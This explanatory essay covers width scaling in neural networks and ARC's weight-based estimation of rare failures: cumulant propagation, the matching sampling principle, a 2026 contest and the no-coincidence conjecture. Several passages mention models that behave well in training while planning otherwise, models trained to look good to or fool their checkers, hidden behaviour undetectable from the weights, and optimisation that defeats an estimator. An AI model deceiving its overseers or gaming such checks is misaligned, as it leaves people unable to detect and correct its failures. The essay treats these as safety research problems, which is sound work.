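Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, trace the discrepancy to the loss function. With squared loss, the error signal f − y grows with the output, so a large output causes an even larger update. With cross-entropy, the error signal is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, whose entries stay between −1 and 1. The logits can then grow without making training unstable.

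For gradient descent with a learning rate proportional to n^(−α), where n is the width, Haas and colleagues prove that the logits grow like n^(1−α) and the hidden layers change by about n^(1/2−α), for α from 1/2 up to 1. At α = 1/2, the change in the hidden layers doesn't depend on width, but the logits grow like √n and the input layer stops learning as the width increases. Below α = 1/2, the hidden activations also grow without bound.

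The experiments used perceptrons up to width 16,384 and GPT models up to width 4,096. With plain gradient descent and cross-entropy loss, the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/√n with width n, on both images and text. For perceptrons trained with squared loss, it fell as 1/n. For GPT models trained with Adam, the scaling was also close to 1/√n, but it moved towards 1/n when the normalisation layers had no trainable parameters. The sizes of the hidden updates in perceptrons already followed the predicted powers of n at width 512.

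These experiments didn't measure rare outputs, but growing logits would strongly affect the probabilities of such outputs. Suppose the safe answer to a query has a logit 5 higher than the harmful answer's at width 256, and the gap grows like √n. At width 4,096 the gap is 20, and the probability of the harmful answer has fallen from about 0.7% to two in a billion. If the harmful answer had the higher logit, its probability would rise from 99.3% to almost 100%. In the limit, p would be the fraction of queries on which the harmful answer has the higher logit. Haas and colleagues suggest that growing logits may partly explain why networks are overconfident.

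Their results also cast doubt on learning-rate transfer as evidence that a network is near a stable limit. The logits of a network with standard starting weights and μP learning rates still grow without bound as width increases. Kalra and Barkeshli's modified standard scaling is similar to this combination, and its best learning rate transferred well across widths for language models and for convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. But when Haas and colleagues tested the combination itself with perceptrons on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best learning rate kept falling with width.

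### Rare failures across width

As of December 2026, no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how the rate of a rare failure changes with a trained network's width.

The closest experiment is probably in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* by Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026). They trained 90 small image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and varied only the width within each of two architectures. In the simpler architecture, accuracy rose from 42% with 4 base channels to 75% with 64. Accuracy on the five hardest of the 100 classes rose from 10% to 53%, a much larger gain than on the five easiest.

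Alnemari and colleagues also checked whether networks of different widths fail on the same images. Of the images that the narrowest or the widest network misclassified, both misclassified only 35%. Given the error rates, this means the widest network failed on about 8% of the images that the narrowest got right. Some or all of this disagreement could be chance, because two training runs at the narrowest width each failed on about 24% of the images that the other got right. They still recommend testing a model at the size that will be deployed. The networks' error rates of 25% to 58% are also far too high for their errors to count as rare events.

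*Beyond NNGP* (2026) measures tail probabilities across widths, but for random networks rather than trained ones. It draws ten million samples at each width (32, 64, 128 and 256) and records how often the output exceeds various multiples of √n. As width grows, the results approach the exponential rates from large deviation theory. Ten million samples reach only about five standard deviations from the mean, so the largest multiple of √n the experiment can check falls from about 0.9 at width 32 to 0.3 at width 256. Wu and colleagues also tested estimates of rare events on random networks.

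A first experiment on trained networks would not need very much compute. If a failure occurs on one input in 10,000, a test set the size of CIFAR-5m would contain about 500 failures, enough to measure the rate at each width to within about 5%. Measuring a failure rate of one in a billion with the same precision would take about 500 billion test inputs per network.

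## Estimating rare outputs from the weights of a random network

A calculation based on a network's weights could estimate how often rare failures occur, using far less computation than testing would need. Wu and colleagues give such a calculation for wide perceptrons with random weights. Like the limit theorems, it relies on large width to be accurate, but it estimates the behavior of a particular network.

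### One network and many inputs

The network has n inputs, L hidden layers of n neurons each, and n outputs. Its weights and inputs are independent Gaussians with mean zero, with variance 2/n for the weights and 1 for the inputs. The task is to estimate the mean of each output over random inputs, given the weights.

If the last step outputs 1 when a danger score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, this mean is p, the network's failure rate. Most infinite-width theorems instead give an average over weights at a fixed input.

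The two averages can be very different, even in extremely wide networks. Let z be the sum entering one neuron in the fourth hidden layer of a ReLU network. In the infinite-width limit, z has variance 2 over random weights. Two random inputs with many entries are almost at right angles, and for such inputs the NNGP recursion gives a correlation of 0.60 between their values of z after three hidden layers. So 60% of the variance comes from the neuron's mean over inputs, which is fixed once the weights are drawn. The other 40% comes from variation between inputs, which has a standard deviation of 0.89.

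A neuron with mean 0 therefore exceeds a threshold of 3 on about 0.04% of inputs, and a neuron with mean −1 on about 0.0004%. Both means are common. Averaging over weights gives an estimate of 1.7% for either neuron, mostly because the average includes other neurons with high means.

### Passing cumulants from layer to layer

Wu and colleagues' method, cumulant propagation, tracks the distribution of the neurons' activations through the network without running the network on any inputs. It describes the distribution by its cumulants, written κ. The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the mean of X, and the second-order κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y. Higher-order cumulants measure the joint variation among larger groups of neurons that isn't reflected in pairwise covariances, and they are all zero for a Gaussian distribution.

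The general definition comes from averages of products. The average of a product equals a sum over all the ways of splitting its factors into groups, where each split contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. For two factors there are two splits:

E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y).

The calculation starts with the inputs, whose variances are 1 and whose other cumulants are zero. It then alternates between two kinds of step.

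The first kind of step passes the cumulants through a weight matrix W. Cumulants are linear in each variable, so if the activations have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, the sums entering the next layer have mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. Transforming a third-order cumulant takes three copies of W, and so on. This step is exact if the incoming cumulants are.

The second kind passes them through the activation function φ, which is harder because φ isn't linear. Wu and colleagues write φ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin

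He₀(u) = 1, He₁(u) = u, He₂(u) = u² − 1, He₃(u) = u³ − 3u.

If u is a standard Gaussian variable, these polynomials are uncorrelated with one another. For a sum Z with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and with u = (Z − μ)/σ, the expansion is

φ(Z) = c₀ + c₁σ He₁(u) + c₂σ² He₂(u)/2! + c₃σ³ He₃(u)/3! + …

The coefficient c_k is the average of φ(Z)He_k(u) over a Gaussian Z, divided by σ^k. So c₀ is the mean of φ, and c₁ is its average slope. For a ReLU with μ = 0 and σ = 1, the first five coefficients are 0.399, 0.5, 0.399, 0 and −0.399.

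If the sums Z₁ and Z₂ are jointly Gaussian, with coefficients c_k and d_k, the covariance after the activation is

Cov(φ(Z₁), φ(Z₂)) = c₁d₁ Cov(Z₁, Z₂) + c₂d₂ Cov(Z₁, Z₂)²/2! + …

For sums that aren't Gaussian, a longer formula adds terms containing higher cumulants, one for each diagram in a certain family. The method keeps cumulants up to order K, drops the smaller terms, and returns the mean at the output.

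Dropping terms makes sense in a wide network because each neuron's sum is close to Gaussian over random inputs, so its higher cumulants are small. Methods that track only means and variances go back at least to Frey and Hinton in 1999. Wu and colleagues extend the calculation to any order and prove how the error shrinks with width.

### Order two in a tiny network

A network with two neurons per layer is small enough to work through by hand. Let the first layer's sums be

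Z₁ = x₁ and Z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. Both sums have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.

After the ReLU, each activation has mean 0.399, mean square 0.5, and variance 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. The order-two method keeps only the leading term of the covariance, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. The exact covariance is 0.180, and including the next Hermite term would give 0.179.

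Suppose a neuron in the second layer subtracts the second activation from the first. Its sum has mean 0 and an estimated variance of 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382. The method treats this sum as Gaussian. A Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has a mean of 0.399σ after a ReLU, so the neuron's estimated mean output is 0.399 × √0.382 = 0.246.

| Method | Estimated mean after the second ReLU |
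|---|---|
| K = 1, ignoring covariances | 0.329 |
| K = 2 | 0.246 |
| Exact answer | 0.178 |

Each added order reduces the error, but the K = 2 estimate is still 38% too high. Part of the error comes from approximating the covariance. With the exact covariance, the estimate would be 0.227. The rest comes from treating the difference between the two activations as Gaussian, when it is exactly zero on the 35% of inputs where both first-layer sums are negative. Both errors shrink in a wide layer, because the covariances between neurons are much smaller and the next sum has many more terms.

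### When the same neuron appears twice

The covariance formula also gives the variance of a single neuron if Z₁ and Z₂ are the same variable. The covariance on the right-hand side is then the neuron's own variance, which is about 1 at any width, so the later terms aren't small. In the tiny network, the leading term alone would give a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, and making the network wider would not reduce this error.

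Different neurons don't cause this problem. The covariance of two different sums adds up n products of independent weights with mixed signs, which mostly cancel. The variance of one sum adds up squares, which can't cancel. In general, Wu and colleagues prove that a cumulant is larger if its order is even and every neuron in it appears an even number of times. Leaving out constants, the typical sizes are:

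| Cumulant of the sums entering a layer | Typical size | At n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of one neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of two neurons | 1/√n | 0.01 |
| Third order | 1/n | 0.0001 |
| Fourth order, each neuron an even number of times | 1/n | 0.0001 |
| Fourth order, otherwise | 1/n^(3/2) | 0.000001 |

The method adjusts for repeated neurons in two ways. One is to expand powers of φ as well as φ itself. A neuron's variance after the activation is the mean of φ² minus the square of the mean of φ. For a Gaussian sum, both means are single-variable integrals with exact formulas for a ReLU. The order-two calculation above handled variances this way. Similar identities rewrite higher cumulants with repeated neurons in terms of powers of φ at different neurons.

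The other adjustment applies when K is odd. The largest ordinary cumulants that the method drops have order K + 1 and a mean square of about n^(−K), which is acceptable. Because K + 1 is even, however, there are also cumulants of that order with paired neurons. Their mean square is about n^(1−K), so dropping them would make the error too large. The method only needs to track their total, which is the sum of the layer's variances for K = 1 and the sum of κ(Z_i, Z_i, Z_j, Z_j) over all i and j for K = 3.

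To test whether the adjustments matter, Wu and colleagues removed both. In networks with four hidden layers, the mean squared error then stopped shrinking as width increased, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling. With the adjustments, the error closely followed n^(−K) at large widths.

### The theorems and the cost of depth

Sampling is the baseline. Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the outputs gives a mean squared error of about ε². At fixed depth, each run takes about n² operations, so the total is about n²/ε².

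Wu and colleagues' two theorems assume a fixed depth, polynomial activations, Gaussian inputs and independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/n. The tolerance ε may shrink as the network gets wider, but no faster than a fixed power of 1/n. Under these conditions, cumulant propagation has a mean squared error of O(ε²) for every output, averaged over the random weights. The first theorem gives a running time of O(n²/ε²), the same as for sampling. The second requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n² and gives a running time of O(n/ε²), a factor of n less than sampling.

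The saving in the second theorem comes from how the method stores the highest-order cumulants. At order three there are n³ of them, and multiplying them all by a weight matrix takes about n⁴ operations. But they can also be written as a sum of products,

T(i, j, k) = Σ_m A(i, m) B(j, m) C(k, m),

averaged over the orderings of i, j and k, where the number of terms is proportional to n. It is then enough to multiply A, B and C by the weight matrix, which takes about n³ operations. This change doesn't affect the estimate. However, each layer adds about 6n terms to the sum, so the total cost grows with the square of the depth.

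ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the theorems don't cover the networks in most of the experiments. Wu and colleagues believe the results extend to a wide class of activations, but they haven't proved it.

Depth also makes the estimates less accurate, which doesn't happen with sampling. From a heuristic analysis, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, as a fraction of the output's variance, is at most

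c_K (L/n)^K,

where c_K depends only on K. Going from four hidden layers to twelve would then multiply this bound by 27 at K = 3 and by 81 at K = 4. In experiments at width 256, the error did grow roughly like L^K in the deeper networks. The same ratio L/n sets the size of the corrections to the infinite-width limit.

No one knows whether an estimate from the weights can match sampling when the depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the tolerance goes to zero. ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, are running a competition to find better methods for random networks.

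### Accuracy at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested the method on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and two to twelve hidden layers, using five sets of random weights for each configuration. They took the true mean from about 17 billion samples per network. To compare costs, they counted arithmetic operations. At width 256, the versions that store cumulants as sums of products compared with sampling as follows:

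| Hidden layers | Mean squared error at the same number of operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Higher than sampling's once K reaches 4 |

The method is exact for networks with one hidden layer. Spreading the sample points more evenly, a standard way to improve sampling, reduced sampling's error by a factor of only 1 to 10. Results were similar for networks with other activations, GELU and tanh. The method did poorly in narrow, deep networks, where a higher K sometimes made it worse.

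The method generally did somewhat worse relative to sampling when compared by running time instead of operation count, though it still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker performance largely to inefficient code for a small fraction of the operations, and they expect better software to fix it.

### Rare events

For the rare-event test, the researchers replaced the last activation with a step function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The mean output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3 for that particular network and neuron. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, counting the step function as the last activation, and the method used K = 3. The researchers sorted the results from 205 sets of random weights into seven groups by true probability.

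Cumulant propagation took about as many operations as running 5,695 samples. An estimate from that many samples is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1/5,695, or about 0.00018. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around two in a million. At that level, 5,695 samples would contain no events about 99% of the time. Sampling would need about six million inputs, roughly 1,100 times as many, to reach a typical relative error of 30%.

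Cumulant propagation did better than every alternative for probabilities down to around two in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit. One alternative used the samples to estimate the mean and variance of the sum entering the step function, then assumed the sum was Gaussian. Another also estimated the third cumulant from the samples. Below the sampling limit, this second alternative did better than the first, but not as well as cumulant propagation. So the third cumulant helps in the tail, and the weights gave a more accurate value for it than the samples did.

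A short calculation shows why the third cumulant matters there. Suppose the threshold is t standard deviations above the mean, and let κ₃ be the third cumulant after rescaling the sum to have variance 1. The leading correction to the Gaussian tail probability is

(κ₃/6)(t² − 1)g(t),

where g is the standard Gaussian density. With κ₃ = 0.05, the correction raises the estimate by 6% at two standard deviations, 75% at four and a half, and 180% at six. The same small departure from a Gaussian therefore matters much more for rarer events.

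The terms left out also become more important further into the tail. With κ₃ = −0.05 and t = 6, the Gaussian probability plus this correction is negative, so a usable estimate would need more terms. In the experiment, none of the methods did much better than guessing zero when the probability was small enough. Higher orders could make the estimates useful at smaller probabilities, but at width 256 they take more compute and don't always help in deep networks.

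### Training on an estimate

The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use them in place of a loss measured on samples. This could help with rare failures, which ordinary training learns about only if it samples them. Suppose a failure happens on one input in a billion and has a loss of a billion. It adds 1 to the average loss, but a training run of 100 million inputs has about a 90% chance of never sampling it. If the training loss were calculated accurately from the weights, every step could take the failure into account. The Alignment Research Center calls this mechanistic training, and hopes it could prevent models from behaving well on every training input while planning to behave differently later.

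Wu and colleagues tried it on a small distillation task, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher was a random network of width 16, the student had width 8, and both had four hidden layers. The loss was the mean squared difference between their outputs A and B, which depends only on means, variances and covariances:

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

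To get the covariance, they treated the two networks as one network with two separate halves that receive the same input. Order-two cumulant propagation then estimated the loss from the weights alone. The comparison run used ordinary stochastic gradient descent with 36 samples per step, which takes a similar number of operations. Both runs lasted 256 steps.

Both students learned to imitate the teacher to some extent, but training on the estimate was slightly less efficient. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the method's accuracy relies on random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns. Second, a loss measured on random samples is too high at some steps and too low at others, so its errors partly cancel over many steps. The calculated loss has no randomness, so an error in one direction can push the weights the same way at every step.

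The distillation loss didn't contain a rare failure, so the experiment doesn't show whether mechanistic training would prevent one. Minimising an estimate is also risky, because gradient descent can lower it either by making failures rarer or by finding weights for which the estimate is too low. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate even for adversarially chosen weights.

### The conjecture behind the method

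The Alignment Research Center conjectures that calculations of this kind can match sampling for any network, and calls this the matching sampling principle. The estimator receives the weights and an explanation of their structure, which can be about as long as the list of weights. Its mean squared error must be no larger than that of sampling with 1/ε² inputs, and it may use no more computation.

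To prevent an explanation from simply stating the answer, the principle requires the network to take a second, random input, called the context, and requires estimates to be good on average over contexts. The explanation is too short to list an answer for each context. For random networks, the weights serve as the context, and the explanation can be empty because there is no structure to describe.

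The estimate must also be "mechanistic", which has no formal definition yet. ARC's informal rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a function of 100 bits has an estimated mean of zero, and then its output is 1 on the first 100 inputs tried. A sampler would estimate the mean as 1. With no other information, a mechanistic estimator would revise its estimate only for those 100 of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, giving a mean of about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. To reach an estimate of 1, it would need an explanation of why the output is always 1. The rule is meant for models that training may have selected to look good on the inputs people check.

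The argument for the principle is that any surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit's mean output is 0.5, but the mean over 10,000 samples is 0.49. Perhaps several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, and the explanation can include the resulting correlations. Or perhaps the output depends on only ten input bits and happens to be 1 in 49% of the 1,024 cases. The explanation can then specify the ten bits, and the estimator can check all the cases.

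ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* provides some evidence from three other random problems: the volume where many random half-spaces overlap, the number of solutions to a random logical formula, and the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones. (A permanent is like a determinant without the minus signs.) Each is an average of a product of simple random functions. The methods for the half-spaces and the logical formulas roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. The method for the permanent is further behind.

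These successes support the conjecture for problems with random parameters, where the explanation is empty. The general version, which Wu and colleagues call bold, implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning from the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

### What the theorems guarantee for one network

The theorems average the squared error over random weights, so they give no upper bound on the error for a particular network. ARC likewise says that adding more cumulants improves the estimate "for most values" of the weights.

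Markov's inequality recovers a statement about most networks. If the mean squared error is ε², then at most a fraction

ε²/δ²

of random networks have an error larger than δ. Suppose someone wants an error of at most one in a billion for all but one network in 1,000. This requires ε² = 10⁻²¹. At width 10,000, with all constants equal to one, the running time in the second theorem is then about 10²⁵ operations. Direct testing is far cheaper. About seven billion clean trials show with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, and they take about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations for a network of fixed depth.

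The comparison is so unfavourable because the theorem's bound is additive. In the experiment, the method was much more accurate on rare events than this bound guarantees, but no theorem covers that experiment, since neither a ReLU nor a step function is a polynomial. The reported error of under 30% is also an average over a group of networks, so up to 9% of the estimates could be off by as much as the group's typical probability.

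For polynomial activations, Wu and colleagues' proof contains a stronger result than the theorems state. It bounds every moment of the error, not only the mean square. For every q, the fraction of networks with an error above δ is at most

(C_q n^(−K/2)/δ)^q,

where C_q is a constant that doesn't depend on the width. Take n = 10,000, K = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁶. With q = 2 and a constant of one, up to one network in 10,000 can have a larger error. With q = 8 the fraction falls to 10⁻¹⁶ if the constant is one, or 10⁻⁸ if it is ten, but if the constant is 100 the bound gives no information. The proof doesn't give its value.

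Even if the constant were known, a network's owner would not know whether that network was one of the exceptions. Sampling can expose a large error in the estimate, but if the estimated failure rate is one in a billion and the true rate is one in a million, 5,695 test inputs have a 99.4% chance of showing no failures.

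## Extending weight-based estimates to trained networks

Cumulant propagation can ignore high-order cumulants in a wide random network because they are tiny. The Alignment Research Center expects training to make a few of them important, and says the algorithm would then have to track those cumulants.

### A rare pattern that low orders miss

Suppose one neuron in the first layer is a detector that outputs 1 if the input x₁ exceeds 4.75 and 0 otherwise. If x₁ is a standard Gaussian variable, the detector fires on about one input in a million. The second layer has 100 neurons. Each receives the detector's output with a weight of 1, plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 from the rest of the network. The danger score Z adds up these 100 neurons with a weight of 0.1 each. (To keep the arithmetic simple, the second layer has no activation function.)

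On ordinary inputs, Z has mean 0 and variance 1. When the detector fires, all 100 neurons rise by 1, so Z rises by 10. If the detector's 100 weights had random signs instead, the changes would mostly cancel and Z would typically move by about 1.

If a score above 6 is dangerous, the true failure rate is about one in a million, because the detector nearly always pushes Z past the threshold. But pairs of neurons show almost no sign of it. The covariance between any two second-layer neurons is 10⁻⁶, while in a random network of width 100 it would typically be about 0.1. The joint cumulants of three, four or more different neurons are also about 10⁻⁶. In a random network they would shrink as the order increases, but here they stay the same size, and there are more groups of neurons to add up at each order. The detector therefore adds about 10^(k−6) to the k-th cumulant of Z:

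| Order k | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's contribution | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

An estimate that stops at third order gives a failure rate of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁹, which is a thousand times too low and almost the same as the rate would be without the detector. Going to sixth order raises the estimate to about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is still 18 times too low, and 100 neurons have about 1.6 billion distinct sixth-order cumulants.

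The hard part is identifying which neuron is the detector. Once it is known, the calculation is easy. We compute the Gaussian tail once with the detector off and once with it on, then average the results, weighted by the probability of each state.

### Structure and advice

Wu and colleagues suggest borrowing what the mathematician Terence Tao calls the dichotomy between structure and randomness. In symbols, the weights would be

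W = S + R,

where S is the part that training selected to lower the loss, and R behaves like random noise. An estimator could analyse S in detail and handle R with the usual cumulants. In the example, S would contain the 100 aligned weights. Wu and colleagues leave the details to future work.

A related proposal is to give the estimator advice, meaning extra information about which high-order dependencies to track. Every network starts out random, so the advice can start out empty and be updated at each gradient step. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the rule for updating the advice as the inductive step. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

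In *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes on this research, the advice for a trained network is learned alongside the network, with the same computation budget as training. The advice can be about as long as the list of weights, like the explanation in the matching sampling principle. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a very specific question that takes n bits to state might need n more bits of advice.

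The advice could be a more structured probability distribution, chosen so that the trained weights look like a typical draw from it. Independent Gaussian weights describe the example network poorly, because they would almost never include 100 equal weights from the same neuron. A distribution that fixes those weights at 1 and leaves the rest random fits much better and gives a shorter description of the network. Finding advice then becomes a problem of compressing the weights.

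ARC itself doubts that this works as stated. A network might begin by computing a one-way function of its weights, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Its behaviour could then depend on a pattern in the result, even if the weights themselves looked random, and compressing the weights would miss that pattern.

The shortest description may also be useless in practice. Mike Winer of ARC cites AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines all its weights, but recovering them means repeating the training run. Winer suggests that advice might consist of a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run. He says ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge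 red flag."

Trained networks also receive real inputs, and nobody has a formula for how those are distributed. Winer would learn the distribution from samples and use the weights only to analyse the model, because training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the data in that way. For example, if the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with known variance and unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from T samples and then calculate the model's average output over the fitted Gaussian. The squared error falls as 1/T, as it does when averaging the model's outputs on the samples, but with a smaller constant.

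This is less reassuring for rare failures. If the samples contain no examples of an unusual kind of input, the fitted distribution may give it far too low a probability. The estimated failure rate would then be wrong even if the analysis of the model were perfect.

### A contest on deeper random networks

Weight-based estimation is still difficult for deep random networks. ARC and AIcrowd's 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge tested it using only random ReLU networks. Contestants wrote programs that take a network's weights and estimate each neuron's mean activation over Gaussian inputs. They tried to minimize a score equal to the mean squared error in the final layer, multiplied by the fraction of the compute budget used or by 0.1, whichever was larger. The rules allowed sampling, although AIcrowd expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it.

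AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced networks four times as deep as those in the warm-up round. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that the organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase to give cumulant methods a better chance.

| Networks | Width n | Depth L | L/n |
|---|---|---|---|
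| Four-layer test of Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 0.016 |
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 0.031 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 0.125 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.016 |

In both main phases, the budget covers about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The ratio L/n is eight times higher in Phase 1 than in Phase 2, so the error bound that Wu and colleagues conjecture, c_K(L/n)^K, is 512 times higher at K = 3.

Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. According to a contestant's forum post, the winners were due to be announced on 15 November, but no final ranking appears to be public as of early December. The organisers planned to base the final ranking on fresh networks. The available scores come from the public leaderboards, mostly through contestants' own write-ups.

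According to AIcrowd, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that ran every network on the same 66,048 inputs, chosen without using the weights. The inputs are points on a sphere, arranged so that any polynomial of degree five or less has exactly the same average over them as over the whole sphere.

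In *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Team Puffi combined structured inputs with a correction based partly on an analytical calculation for the early layers. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of the contestants' write-ups, reports that this correction reduced the error by about 18%. It also mentions two leading entries with much better scores that no published technique could explain. Both disappeared from the leaderboard in the final rescoring.

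Infinite-width theory was useful for choosing inputs. The contestant kaileh57 used the NNGP kernel at depth 32 to study fixed sets of up to 66,048 inputs with nonnegative weights. According to jamesrahenry, the resulting theorem shows that no such set can beat the 66,048-point design by more than about 0.02%, as measured by the kernel. Measured error on actual networks was about 14% below the kernel's prediction.

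Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, used no sampling and did worse than plain sampling. Tracking the full third-order cumulants would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the entire budget, so Pepper used a cheaper approximation. When a closely related version of the estimator was given the true means and covariances at every layer as a diagnostic test, its error was 4.7 times lower than that of a refined form of sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. So the formulas were reasonably good when their inputs were right, but errors in the means and covariances built up over 32 layers.

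*Everything we tried*, by the one-person team 504aldo, reports that the cumulant methods came out far ahead in Phase 2. The team was around tenth on the public leaderboard in September. Its estimator adds an approximate fourth order to the third-order method of Wu and colleagues.

| Phase | Method | Score | Relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| 1 | skye_nygaard, fixed inputs | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 times better |
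| 1 | Team Puffi, structured inputs and correction | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 times better |
| 1 | Pepper, no sampling | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 times worse |
| 2 | Plain sampling | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | |
| 2 | 504aldo, cumulants | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ | About 220 times better |

Doubling the number of samples halves the squared error, so above the 10% floor, plain sampling's score doesn't depend on how much of the budget it uses. Plain sampling would therefore need about 220 times as much computation to match 504aldo's accuracy. The leading entry in September scored better still, at about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹.

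Most of the gain came from the third cumulant. With only means and covariances, the mean squared error was 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. An early version of the third-order method reduced it to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the approximate fourth-order method halved that. But the fourth-order approximation uses one number per layer that 504aldo fitted using eight random networks. There is no reason to expect the same numbers to work after training.

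The contest also measured average activations, not rare events. 504aldo's score came from a raw mean squared error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, which is a typical error of about 0.00015 per neuron. If the output were a failure probability, an error that large would hide a true rate of one in a million.

### Does every rare behaviour have an explanation?

Advice can help only if the network has some structure to describe. ARC's case for the matching sampling principle relies on its no-coincidence principle, the idea that any surprising behaviour has a structural cause. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) explain a precise version of this principle, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, and try to adapt it to neural networks.

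The original conjecture is about random reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits so that no two inputs give the same output. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros, and each gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^(−n), so a random circuit should violate P on about 2^n inputs. For n = 10 that is 1,024 inputs, and the chance that P holds is about e^(−1024), or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

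Checking P directly means trying all 2^(2n) inputs. The conjecture says that there is a fast verifier, a program that reads the circuit along with a proposed explanation and meets two conditions:

- If the circuit has property P, the verifier accepts some explanation.
- For 99% of random circuits, the verifier accepts no explanation.

The verifier can wrongly accept almost 1% of circuits, far more than the share that have P, so it doesn't have to prove P. It only needs to recognise some unusual structure that all circuits with P have. Dunbar and Aaronson say that if the conjecture is true, it is evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If it is false, circuits that nobody can make sense of may be common, and we should expect AI models to contain them.

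Stating a version for neural networks requires random networks whose outputs at different inputs are nearly independent. Otherwise, a property that looks rare might be a side effect of correlated outputs. Random ReLU networks don't meet this requirement because their outputs at different inputs become more correlated as depth increases.

Dunbar and Aaronson showed that, with suitably scaled weights and enough width and depth, the outputs become nearly independent exactly when φ is nonlinear and

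E[φ(z)] = 0 for a standard Gaussian z.

The reason is in how one layer changes a correlation ρ. With the Hermite coefficients c_k of φ, the new correlation is

(c₀² + c₁²ρ + c₂²ρ²/2! + …) / E[φ(z)²].

If ρ = 0, only c₀² remains, where c₀ is the mean of φ. A ReLU layer therefore gives uncorrelated inputs a correlation of 0.159/0.5 = 0.32. Subtracting 0.399 from the ReLU makes its mean zero, and a small correlation then shrinks by about 27% in each layer. The function tanh already has mean zero.

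These probabilities are taken over random weights with the inputs fixed. The derivation uses Roberts and Yaida's first-order expansion in 1/n. At finite width, Dunbar and Aaronson establish only that the dependence between outputs shrinks polynomially as the width grows. Making this dependence exponentially small in the depth may require the width to grow exponentially with depth. By contrast, random reversible circuits have exponentially small dependence at polynomial size.

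Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth proportional to log n. It concerns networks where none of the 2^n inputs made up of +1s and −1s gives an output that is negative in every entry. This property is supposed to be rare, but as stated it doesn't seem to be. If the outputs were independent, each would be entirely negative with probability 2^(−n), so the expected number among 2^n inputs would be one. The chance of there being none would be about 37%, so no verifier could accept all the networks with the property while rejecting 99% of random ones. Requiring only the first n/2 entries to be negative would solve this, because the expected number would rise to 2^(n/2). They take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

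### Why the training history matters

Cryptographic results show that a network can have behaviour that no efficient inspection of its weights would detect. This is consistent with the no-coincidence conjecture, which requires only that an explanation exists, not that anyone can find it from the finished weights.

ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record new structure as it forms. In the earlier example, someone watching training could see a gradient step, computed from an example with x₁ above 4.75, push the detector's 100 weights in the same direction, whereas someone with only the finished network would have to search all its neurons for the detector. Each step makes a small change in response to known data, so explaining the changes one at a time may be easier than explaining the final result.

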